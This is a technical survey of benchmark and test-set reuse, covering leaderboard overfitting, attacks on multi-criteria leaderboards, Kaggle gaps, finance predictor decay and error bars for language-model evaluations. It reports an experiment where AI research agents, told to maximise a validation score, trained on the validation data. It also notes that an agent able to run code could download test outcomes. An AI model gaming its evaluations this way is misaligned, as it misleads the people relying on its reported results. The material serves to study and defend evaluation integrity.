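The Ladder protects a test set because few submissions can become the best, but many more can when submissions are judged on several criteria. Suppose three models have the following error rates.

| Model | Errors on task A | Errors on task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The third model would not set a record for average score, but it is the best for someone who cares only about task B. If users can choose how to weight the tasks, an organiser who wants to show each user the best model has to reveal something about all three models.

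Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculate how much this costs. They ask how many test cases an organiser needs to report the best score so far accurately, under any weighting of $d$ criteria, when $k$ submissions can depend on all earlier feedback. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, the worst-case requirement is

$$n \propto \begin{cases}\log k & \text{for any fixed number of criteria}\\ \sqrt k & \text{once } d \text{ is at least a constant times } \log k\end{cases}$$

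Increasing the number of submissions $k$ from 100 to a million triples $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt k$ by 100. The $\sqrt k$ requirement is as high as it would be if the organiser had to report an accurate score for every submission, so publishing only the best scores no longer reduces it.

To prove this, Allouah and Duchi construct a sequence of models, each of which is clearly the best under some weighting of the criteria. They then add to each model a small component, and chance determines how well that component performs on the test set. Since each model is certain to win under its own weighting, the published score always reveals how well its component happened to perform. The maximum length of such a sequence grows exponentially with the number of criteria, so the number of criteria needs to grow only with $\log k$. Publishing the winner's name without a score doesn't avoid the $\sqrt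 k$ requirement. Letting users compare models on only one criterion at a time helps more, because the maximum length then grows only in proportion to the number of criteria.

They also attacked stored results from four benchmarks for language models. The attack needed no new model runs and worked as follows.

1. Use a separate set of questions to choose two good models that make different mistakes.
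2. Create thousands of *routers*, each of which uses a random rule to decide which of the two models answers each question.
3. Submit the routers and keep the rules that the feedback shows to be promising.
4. For each question, use the model chosen by the majority of those rules.

The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. With *scalar* feedback, the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score. With *Pareto* feedback, it published a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one. They ran 250 trials, dividing the questions differently each time into a reused set and a held-out set. A *false winner* is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

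| Benchmark | Criteria | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| LiveBench | 6 | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 points | 7.2 points |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Average | | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.4 points | 4.1 points |

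The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions. The table gives its 90th percentile across trials.

The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions, so every first place was false. The amount of feedback explains much of the difference. On HELM Capabilities, Pareto feedback released the scores of about 1,000 random routers per trial, while scalar feedback released about two. On HELM Lite, scalar feedback released almost none, which explains the false-winner rate of 0.8%. Without HELM Lite, the average false-winner rates would be 94% for Pareto feedback and 64% for scalar feedback. The choice of feedback therefore matters, but even a single ranking is far from safe against a deliberate attack.

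The leaderboards in these tests published every new record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than 0.5 points on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 66.8% with Pareto feedback and 8.4% with scalar feedback. Larger margins reduced false winners further but began to hide real improvements. Allouah and Duchi also propose a *Frontier Ladder*, which adds noise and publishes a model's scores only if it improves on the previous best by a set margin under at least one weighting.

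Allouah and Duchi stress that their attacks show a vulnerability exists, but not how often ordinary development runs into it. Few developers would submit 32,768 random routers. The reused test sets were also fairly small, at 204 to 2,721 questions, and on the Open LLM Leaderboard the router had only seven real models to beat. But the result does weaken Blum and Hardt's reassuring suggestion that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Researchers who follow scores on ten tasks can react to many more results.

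### Choosing a budget, a score and a final set

The majority-vote formula implies that an attacker needs about $10n\delta^2$ submissions to inflate a score by a small amount $\delta$ on a test with $n$ yes-or-no questions. A 1,000-question test can therefore allow about 25 submissions if inflation must stay below 5 percentage points. Allowing about 100 submissions while keeping inflation below 1 percentage point requires 100,000 questions.

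That budget is for a participant who may be trying to cheat, and an honest team can usually use a larger one safely. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), on AI research agents, notes that heavily reused benchmarks have often stayed useful for longer than worst-case theory suggests. An automated agent still needs a fixed budget, because it can make thousands of submissions without anyone intending an attack. A single budget should cover all participants who share results and all the accounts each of them holds. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

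Rounding scores offers limited protection. According to Blum and Hardt, the majority attack still works with Kaggle's usual five decimal places on any test set of up to 10 billion items. Rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points doesn't stop it either. On 1,000 questions, about 12 of 100 random answer sheets would have scores that don't round to 50%. Reversing the low-scoring sheets among those 12 and then taking a majority vote of the 12 would give a score of about 58.5%. Reporting only whether a model beat the previous best by a stated margin is safer, because most submissions then reveal very little.

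If a benchmark has several criteria, the organiser can report only a fixed weighted average during development and publish the separate scores at the end. However, a developer may need separate scores to find out what is wrong with a model. A second set of questions, used only for diagnosis, can provide these without exposing the test set.

The final ranking should use only examples that never contributed to a reported score, as *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends for judging contestants. The evaluator should use these examples once, to test one model or a short list named in advance, and correct for the number of models on the list.

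Asking an AI agent not to look at the final test set is not enough. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a search in which an agent tried different ways of combining forecasts. The researchers assembled the final test data, for 2017 to 2025, only after the search had ended. The paper also recommends restricting the agent's access to files and turning off its internet connection, since an agent that can run code could download the outcomes.

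For a weak signal, the final set should usually get most of the data left after training and validation. A developer can't use a small reused test set to tell a real improvement from luck, and so loses little by not seeing its scores. Moving those cases to the final set makes the final result, the only one that counts, more precise.

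## How much overfitting test-set reuse has caused

Researchers have also measured the overfitting that test-set reuse causes in ordinary work, where nobody is attacking the leaderboard, and the results seem to conflict. Years of heavy reuse have inflated machine learning scores only slightly, but many published predictors of stock returns did badly when researchers retested them on longer samples.

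### Public and private scores on Kaggle

The competition platform Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their public score after every submission, and the private score decides the final ranking. If reuse causes overfitting, public scores should be higher than private ones.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores differed by less than 2 percentage points on average, and either was about equally likely to be higher. Five competitions had larger gaps. One had a non-random split, and the other four had very little test data. Three of those four had a public or private set of 90 to 209 items, and the fourth had recordings from only seven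 people.

Overfitting was easier to see among the top 10% of submissions, but it was only about 1 point in the most popular competitions. Many of these gaps were statistically significant because the test sets were large. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items. They did not study regression competitions, which are closer to forecasting returns.

Some participants did overfit badly. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect Higgs bosons, with almost 2,000 participants, in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. That team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other competitions in which public and final scores diverged, but it selected those with the largest gaps, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

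Some well-known tests have far fewer than 10,000 items. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. They acknowledged a risk of overfitting, but that doesn't show how much occurred.

### Rebuilding two image benchmarks

For about a decade, researchers had compared image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and on ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) followed the original procedures to build new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

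They divide the drop into three parts. If $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ are a model's accuracy on the old and new test sets, and $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ are its accuracy on all images that the old and new procedures could have produced, then

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S-A_D)}_{\text{overfitting from reuse}} + \underbrace{(A_D-A_{D'})}_{\text{harder images}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'}-A_{S'})}_{\text{chance in the new sample}}$$

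Chance accounts for at most about 1 point of the drop. To separate the effects of overfitting and harder images, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. The newer models' scores fell less. Overfitting should have had the opposite effect, because researchers had more time to adapt newer models to the old test sets. The best CIFAR-10 model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method dropped from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Harder images are therefore the likelier cause. Selecting only the easiest of the new candidate images for ImageNet restored the original scores almost exactly.

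This is strong evidence that most of the progress was real, but it can't rule out a small bias. Harder images spread the models' scores further apart, which could hide slight overfitting in the newer models. The comparison also can't detect a bias that raised every score equally.

The ranking was also less stable at the top. The model that ranked first on the old ImageNet test, with 82.9%, came third on the new one, and the model that had ranked fourth, with 82.5%, came first. Their scores on the new images both round to 72.2%.

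### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Textbooks forbid choosing a model's *hyperparameters*, such as how fast it learns, by its test score. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured the effect of doing so in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026). They tested eight model designs on each of two image-type and three language benchmarks, and repeated the following procedure 30 times for each design.

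1. Draw new training, validation and test sets from the available data.
2. Train 30 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters.
3. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
4. Subtract the first model's test score from the second's. The difference is the inflation from tuning on the test set.

The experiment used 36,000 trained models. The table averages the published results over the eight designs. The test-set sizes are approximations based on how the experiment divided the data.

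| Benchmark | Test items | Average inflation | Best design's lead over the second | Runs with no inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 11,000 | 0.12 points | 0.68 points | 48% |
| CoLA (grammar) | 1,760 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 20% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 750 | 1.28 | 0.27 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 740 | 1.13 | 0.34 | 41% |
| RTE (logical inference) | 510 | 1.80 | 0.54 | 26% |

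The inflation was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark. It was smaller than the standard deviation of a design's score across runs in 20 of the 24 combinations in the main experiment and 15 of the 16 in the appendix. In runs with no inflation, both rules had nearly always picked the same model.

Tuning on the test set raised the designs' scores by similar amounts, so it hardly changed the rankings. The order stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, two adjacent designs swapped places without changing which design ranked first. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the practice is relatively benign when everyone follows it, and encourage researchers to report it openly.

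The condition that everyone follows the same practice is essential, because on MRPC, MNIST-1D and RTE the average inflation was larger than the best design's lead. If the developers of the second-best design had been the only ones to tune on the test set, their design would have come first on all three.

Run-to-run variation is also a lenient standard because each run used different test items. Competing models on a real benchmark answer the same items, so some of that variation would affect them all equally. The rankings compared averages of 30 runs, but a developer often reports only one.

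The experiment tested a mild form of reuse. The search was random, so earlier scores did not guide later choices, and it covered only 30 sets of hyperparameters. A check with 100 sets gave similar results for one design. The experiment did not test regression or the combined effect of many teams using one benchmark for years.

### AI research agents under restricted feedback

The June 2026 study *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tests a possible reason why reuse does so little harm. A successful strategy that can be described in a few words can't contain much information about the particular items used to select it. This can be tested with AI agents because, unlike a human researcher, a new agent has no information about an earlier agent's experiments.

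The experiment covered eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predictions from census data.

1. An agent called the explorer trained models and saw their scores on a reused validation set. It could continue for several hundred rounds.
2. Each time the explorer set a new best score, a second agent described the strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
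3. A new agent received only this description and the training data, and trained its own model.
4. The researchers compared the two models' validation scores.

The new agent's model scored within 5% of the explorer's for 38 of 41 strategies. New agents given no description did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the descriptions conveyed something useful. The explorer's scores on separate held-out data were also close to its validation scores.

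The small gaps are an experimental finding, since a short description does not by itself guarantee a small error. With 5,000 validation items and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the study's formula for 32-token descriptions gives a 95% margin of about 20 percentage points, because it covers every possible string of tokens.

Restricting what the explorer sees gives a much better guarantee. In a second experiment, a variant of the Ladder told the explorer only whether each model had beaten the previous best. The explorer could submit up to 50 models and had to stop after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the model that sets the $j$-th record can depend on at most $\binom{49}{j-1}$ different histories of feedback. Dividing a 5% chance of error equally among the seven possible records gives a margin of

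$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\left(\frac{2\times 7}{0.05}\binom{49}{j-1}\right)}$$

for $n$ validation items. With 5,000 items, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh, and all the margins hold together with 95% confidence. A more exact calculation for accuracy scores reduced them to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the task and the record. The gaps between validation and held-out accuracy on the five classification tasks were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

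On all eight tasks, explorers with yes-or-no feedback did about as well as, or better than, explorers that saw numerical scores when tested on held-out data. This suggests that the explorers were mostly choosing between strategies that differed by a lot.

In a third experiment, the researchers gave explorers the validation examples and their answers, and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For some tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels, to make overfitting easier. On every task, the explorers found ways to train on the validation data. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. New agents working from 128-token descriptions failed to reproduce the validation score in all 38 of those cases and in 6 of the other 64.

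Failure to reproduce a score from a short description is therefore good evidence of gross overfitting. However, training on the answers is leakage, which is much more extreme than ordinary reuse. The 5% tolerance is also too wide to detect small biases. If an explorer's model had 94% accuracy, a new agent's model would pass with 90%.

### Why the effect was small

Besides short descriptions, another explanation is that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) examined 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. When two models share most of their errors, an unusually easy test set raises both scores and hardly affects which model scores higher. Random variation in the difference between their scores is about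 37% smaller than it would be with independent errors.

ImageNet's large validation set would protect against overfitting even if models were not similar. Mania and colleagues calculate that researchers could test about 257,000 models on its 50,000 images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within 1 percentage point of its model's true accuracy. Accounting for similarity raises the number of models roughly fourfold. Both figures assume that researchers chose the models without using earlier test results.

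Similarity between models helps less when researchers want to detect a small improvement, because similar models also have similar true scores. The 20 best designs from an automated search on CIFAR-10 agreed on 97.6% of images, so two typical designs could differ in accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points.

The size of the real gains probably matters most. The models that Recht and colleagues tested ranged from 83% to 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and from 21% to 83% on ImageNet. Chance moves a typical score by only about 0.2 points on their test sets of 10,000 and 50,000 images.

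### Published predictors of stock returns

Finance has a much worse record. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) retested 29 variables that other researchers had proposed for predicting whether shares would beat a safe asset. The data ran to the end of 2021 and included the periods in which the original researchers had found the relationships. More than a third of the variables were no longer significant even in-sample. Half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample, so at most about a third passed both tests.

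The other two thirds may still include real predictors. With 720 months of data, a full-sample test detects a real predictor with an R² of 0.5% only about 48% of the time. If all 29 had been real signals of that strength, about half would still have failed in-sample.

Selecting results for significance also exaggerates real signals. Over 600 months, a predictor with an R² of 0.5% has an expected t-statistic of 1.7. If researchers publish it only when the t-statistic exceeds 1.96, the published t-statistic averages about 2.7. In fresh data of the same length, the estimated effect would be about 35% smaller on average, even though the signal had not changed and the researchers had tried only one predictor.

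In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) separate the decline caused by this kind of bias from the decline caused by investors reading the research and trading on it. They studied 97 variables that predict which stocks will do better. For each variable, they measured the return from buying the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the worst.

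| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall from the original sample |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 0.582% | |
| After the sample ended, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated falls come from a regression that compares each predictor with itself, so they differ slightly from the falls in the average returns. Selection bias disappears as soon as the original sample ends, on average 56 months before publication, and few investors would have known about the predictor by then. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper limit on selection bias and attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publications.

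Other evidence also points to trading as a cause of the decline. After publication, returns held up better for predictors that were expensive to trade on, and trading in the relevant stocks increased. Image recognition has no comparable effect, because publishing a better method does not change the photographs.

A third possible cause is that the relationship itself changed. Any change between the end of the sample and publication would be included in the 26%. A weakening relationship would make 26% an overestimate of selection bias, but a strengthening one could hide some of the bias, so 26% is not a strict upper limit.

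A relationship that changed is hard to distinguish from one that never existed. An earlier version of the retest, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* by Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, estimates each relationship separately in the two halves of the data. The estimated direction reversed for 8 of the first 18 newer variables it lists. Economic change could explain the reversals, but a useless predictor would also reverse half the time by chance. Even for a stable signal with an R² of 0.5%, the estimated direction would reverse about 20% of the time with 300 months in each half.

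*Why and how systematic strategies decay* finds that the year of publication explains 30% of the variation in how much the Sharpe ratios of stock-picking strategies fell, with larger falls for newer strategies. The effect of overfitting is similarly hard to isolate here, because researchers may have searched through more candidates in later years, or more investors may have been ready to trade on what they found. The other important variables relate directly to overfitting.

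### When is reuse harmless?

One explanation for the difference between the two fields is that reuse is harmless only when the true differences between models are larger than the selection bias. A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose the models' true scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to each measured score. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average that is due to luck is

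$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

This formula does not include the number of models because testing more models increases the expected selection bias and the winner's expected true quality in the same proportion. This helps explain how competitions with tens of thousands of submissions could still identify good models. The values of $\tau$ in the table are illustrative.

| Models compared | $\tau$ | $\sigma$ | Share due to luck |
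|---|---|---|---|
| A decade of ImageNet models | 5 points | 0.2 points | 0.2% |
| Leading ImageNet models of one year | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 50% |
| Market predictors over 600 months, by t-statistic | 0.5 | 1 | 80% |

If the predictors researchers tried had an average true return of zero, then by this formula McLean and Pontiff's 26% implies that true differences between predictors were about 1.7 times as large as differences due to luck. This is plausible because predictors that choose between thousands of stocks usually have stronger signals than those that time the whole market.

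The evidence from machine learning mostly fits the original explanation too. Rankings held up when models were far apart and changed when they were close, and the largest gaps on Kaggle came mainly from very small test sets. But the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues shows that this explanation is too strict for rankings. On MRPC, the inflation was almost five times the best design's lead, yet that design stayed first because the competing designs' scores were inflated by similar amounts. A ranking holds if the true differences between models exceed the differences in their selection bias. Estimating the winner's true accuracy still requires accounting for the whole bias.

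Large true differences also do not protect against someone who deliberately exploits the feedback, as in the attacks on leaderboards with several criteria. The formula assumes that each model's luck is independent of its design, and these attacks violate it.

Trading and economic change also reduce returns, so finance is not a clean test of the explanation. But the arithmetic for weak signals doesn't depend on either. If the agents in the June 2026 study had forecast the direction of 600 monthly returns, their yes-or-no feedback would have guaranteed that measured accuracy was within 6.9 percentage points of true accuracy for the first record and within 13.6 for the seventh. A real signal with an R² of 0.5% improves accuracy by only about 2 points.

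Before trusting a winner, an evaluator can estimate how much of its lead is due to luck. The variance of the measured scores is roughly $\tau^2+\sigma^2$, and the evaluator can estimate $\sigma^2$ from the size of the test set. For example, if the candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points and each score has a standard error of 0.5 points, luck accounts for about 69% of the winner's expected lead over the average. The calculation should include every model tried, because the leaders are a selected group. If the models make similar mistakes, $\sigma$ should include only the luck they don't share.

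## Comparing the capabilities of language models on a reused benchmark

Before trusting a lead on a benchmark, an evaluator needs to know how much chance affected each score. An ordinary regression gives the same forecast every time it sees the same case, so chance affects its score only through which test cases were chosen. A language model's score can also vary by chance because the model may answer the same question differently each time.

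### Data noise and prediction noise

Let $A(x,\varepsilon)$ be model A's score on question $x$, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The symbol $\varepsilon$ stands for the random choices the model makes while writing its answer. Wang splits the variance of the score in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x(\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon A)}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x(\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon A)}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

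*Data noise* exists because some questions are harder than others, so a different set of questions would give a different score. *Prediction noise* comes from the model's varying answers to each question. With $n$ questions and $K$ answers to each, the standard error of the average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{data noise} + \text{prediction noise}/K}{n}}$$

More questions reduce both kinds of noise, while more answers per question reduce only the second.

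In the earlier example of 100 true-or-false questions, the choice of questions alone gave each score a standard deviation of 5 points. Rerunning the test on the same questions measures only prediction noise, so if the models always gave the same answers, their scores would not vary between reruns. Measuring prediction noise is enough for someone who cares about those particular questions, but not for someone who wants to know how good the model is at programming.

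The error bars on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, account only for variation between reruns. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recalculated them for 17 models. The published error bars did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. All 16 pairs overlapped once the error bars also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects each model to its tools.

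Some evaluators try to remove prediction noise by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that this may only convert it into data noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The data noise is then 1/12 and the prediction noise 1/6. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so the prediction noise disappears but the data noise rises to 1/4, which equals the previous total. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

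### Comparing two models on the same questions

A *paired comparison* takes the difference between two models' scores on each question and then averages the differences. Their variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

Models tend to find the same questions hard, so the covariance is usually positive and the comparison becomes more precise at no extra cost.

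On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models with about 50% accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\times 0.25/164}$, or 5.5 percentage points, so a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. The table gives Wang's rounded figures for typical pairs of models.

| Comparison | Standard error | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
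| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes most of the data noise, and averaging removes the prediction noise. Each kind of noise is roughly half of the total here, so an evaluator who uses only one of these methods still needs a difference of 8 points to tell two models apart.

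For a paired comparison with one answer per question, Wang gives a rule of thumb:

$$\mathrm{SE}(A-B) \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of either model. The rule is exact for two models that have the same chance $x$ of answering each question correctly, if $x$ follows a Beta$(p,1-p)$ distribution. Under that distribution, a model answers most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Each model's prediction noise is then $\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)] = p(1-p)/2$, the two add up to $p(1-p)$, and the data noise cancels. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the rule fitted most benchmarks well.

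The rule gives a standard error of 1.8 points for an accuracy of 79% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, so a lead must reach 3.6 points to be significant. The median record-breaking improvement in 2025 was 0.8 points. An evaluator would need about 20,000 tasks, with one answer per task, to detect a true difference of that size 80% of the time.

Miller gives a general formula for the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that a test will usually find. For 80% power at the 5% level, it is

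$$2.80\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K}{n}}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the data noise of the difference, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the two models' prediction noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Averaging helps most when the two models are closely related. Wang describes two versions of a model that developers trained from the same starting point and tested repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified. Version B scored higher throughout training. Wang checked this lead by repeatedly redrawing the 500 tasks at random. With separate draws for each version, the lead was well within the noise. With the same draws for both, the lead was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive *checkpoints* (saved copies of a model during training) increased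 it to 3.5 standard errors.

The size of the increase makes sense. The standard error from data noise was only about a sixth of that from prediction noise, so averaging five results should multiply the ratio by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1/36+1}{1/36+1/5}} \approx 2.1$$

Every checkpoint on a training curve is tested on the same questions, so the curve can't show data noise. It was still a good guide here because the paired data noise was so small. A significant difference between two trained models doesn't prove that one training method is better. On one benchmark, Wang compared models that differed only in their random training seeds and found significant differences more often than chance would produce.

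### Related questions and small samples

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks instead ask several questions about one passage or translate each question into several languages. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all the related questions wrong. Miller recommends a *clustered standard error*, which adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

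$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\bar s$ is the average score and $c$ is a group of related questions. For a paired comparison, the evaluator uses score differences instead of scores. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Clusters matter even more when a computer generates the questions from templates. GSM-Symbolic takes school mathematics problems and varies details such as the numbers. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from it and tested a small mathematics model on them. Its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the sets used 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they used 10 templates with 10 variants each.

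The average-correlation formula for the effective number of trials also applies to questions. Qiu estimated that scores on two problems from the same template have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.74, so ten variants give only as much information as 1.3 independent problems, and even a million would give less than 1.4. SWE-bench draws its tasks from 12 software projects, and the correlation within a project is only about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random still increased the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

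A clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu found that with ten templates, resampling whole templates gave 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. Estimating $\rho$ from a separate set of problems and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly raised coverage to at least 93%.

On a small benchmark, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side can be misleading even when the questions are independent, because it assumes a normal distribution. If a model answers 20 of 20 questions correctly, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that these 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that treats every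 accuracy as equally likely beforehand. For 20 out of 20, both run from about 84% to 100%.

### Prompts and judges

Evaluators often have another language model grade the answers. The score then depends on the judge and on the wording of the prompts, and adding questions doesn't average out either effect. Leaving out the interactions between them, the variance of a score from $N$ questions, $V$ prompts and $M$ judges is roughly

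$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}$$

Most published error bars include at most the first term. For safety ratings and political texts, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were two to three times as wide.

Messing also used language models to judge matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. With one judge, one prompt and 2,000 matches, the usual 95% interval contained the average result over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time. It contained that average more often with 100 matches, because adding matches narrowed the interval but left it centred on the result from one judge and prompt.

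The correction matters less on tests with an answer key. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the wording of the prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. The corrected intervals allow for judges and prompts that the evaluator didn't try, so they are too wide for someone interested only in a fixed panel of judges. In a paired comparison, a judge's general strictness cancels out because it affects both models, but a preference for one model's style does not. Messing's method does not measure that preference.

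### Benchmarks for choosing between training methods

Developers often compare training methods on small models, because training several large ones would cost too much. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, investigated which benchmarks make such comparisons reliable. They define a benchmark's *signal-to-noise ratio* as

$$\frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|\,/\,\bar m}{s\,/\,\bar c}$$

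The numerator is the largest difference between the final scores of any two models trained with similar computing power, divided by the average score of all the models. The denominator is the standard deviation $s$ of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average $\bar c$ of those scores.

Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 different collections of text, at several sizes up to about a billion parameters. For each benchmark, they counted how often the small models' scores put two collections in the same order as the largest models' scores did. The signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation in this *decision accuracy* between benchmarks, while signal and noise each predicted it poorly alone. They chose this measure of signal from about 20 because it had the highest correlation, but the second-best measure's correlation was almost as high,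 so selection bias probably had little effect.

Changing how a benchmark scores answers can improve its signal-to-noise ratio. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 and decision accuracy rose from 68% to 95% when the pass rate was replaced with a measure of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. Small models fail most of these problems, so their pass rates differ little.

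Adding questions improved every benchmark up to about 1,000 questions, but some improved little after that. AutoBencher, which has about 33,000 machine-written questions, stopped improving at around 2,000. A sample of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy, a school science test, led to better decisions than all of MMLU, which has more than ten times as many questions.

A likely reason is that part of the noise affects many questions at once. A checkpoint may be slightly worse at a whole type of question, and more questions of that type won't average this out. If the shared noise has a standard deviation of $a$ and each question adds independent noise of $b$, the total for $n$ questions is

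$$\sqrt{a^2+\frac{b^2}{n}}$$

If $a$ is 0.5 points and $b$ is 30 points, the noise is 1.07 points with 1,000 questions and 0.58 points with 10,000, and it never falls below 0.5 points.

The ratio doesn't include data noise, because all the checkpoints answer the same questions. It also depends on which models are compared. For SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, it was 8.7 among models of about 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 among models of about 32 billion, whose scores were closer together.

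### Picking the best checkpoint or private variant

Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark score is a common form of reuse. In Heineman and colleagues' experiments, the ARC Challenge scores of a billion-parameter model's last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 points. If these differences were all luck, reporting the best checkpoint would inflate the score by about 0.85 points. If the model answers deterministically, rerunning the best checkpoint will give the same score, and only new questions can show that the checkpoint was lucky.

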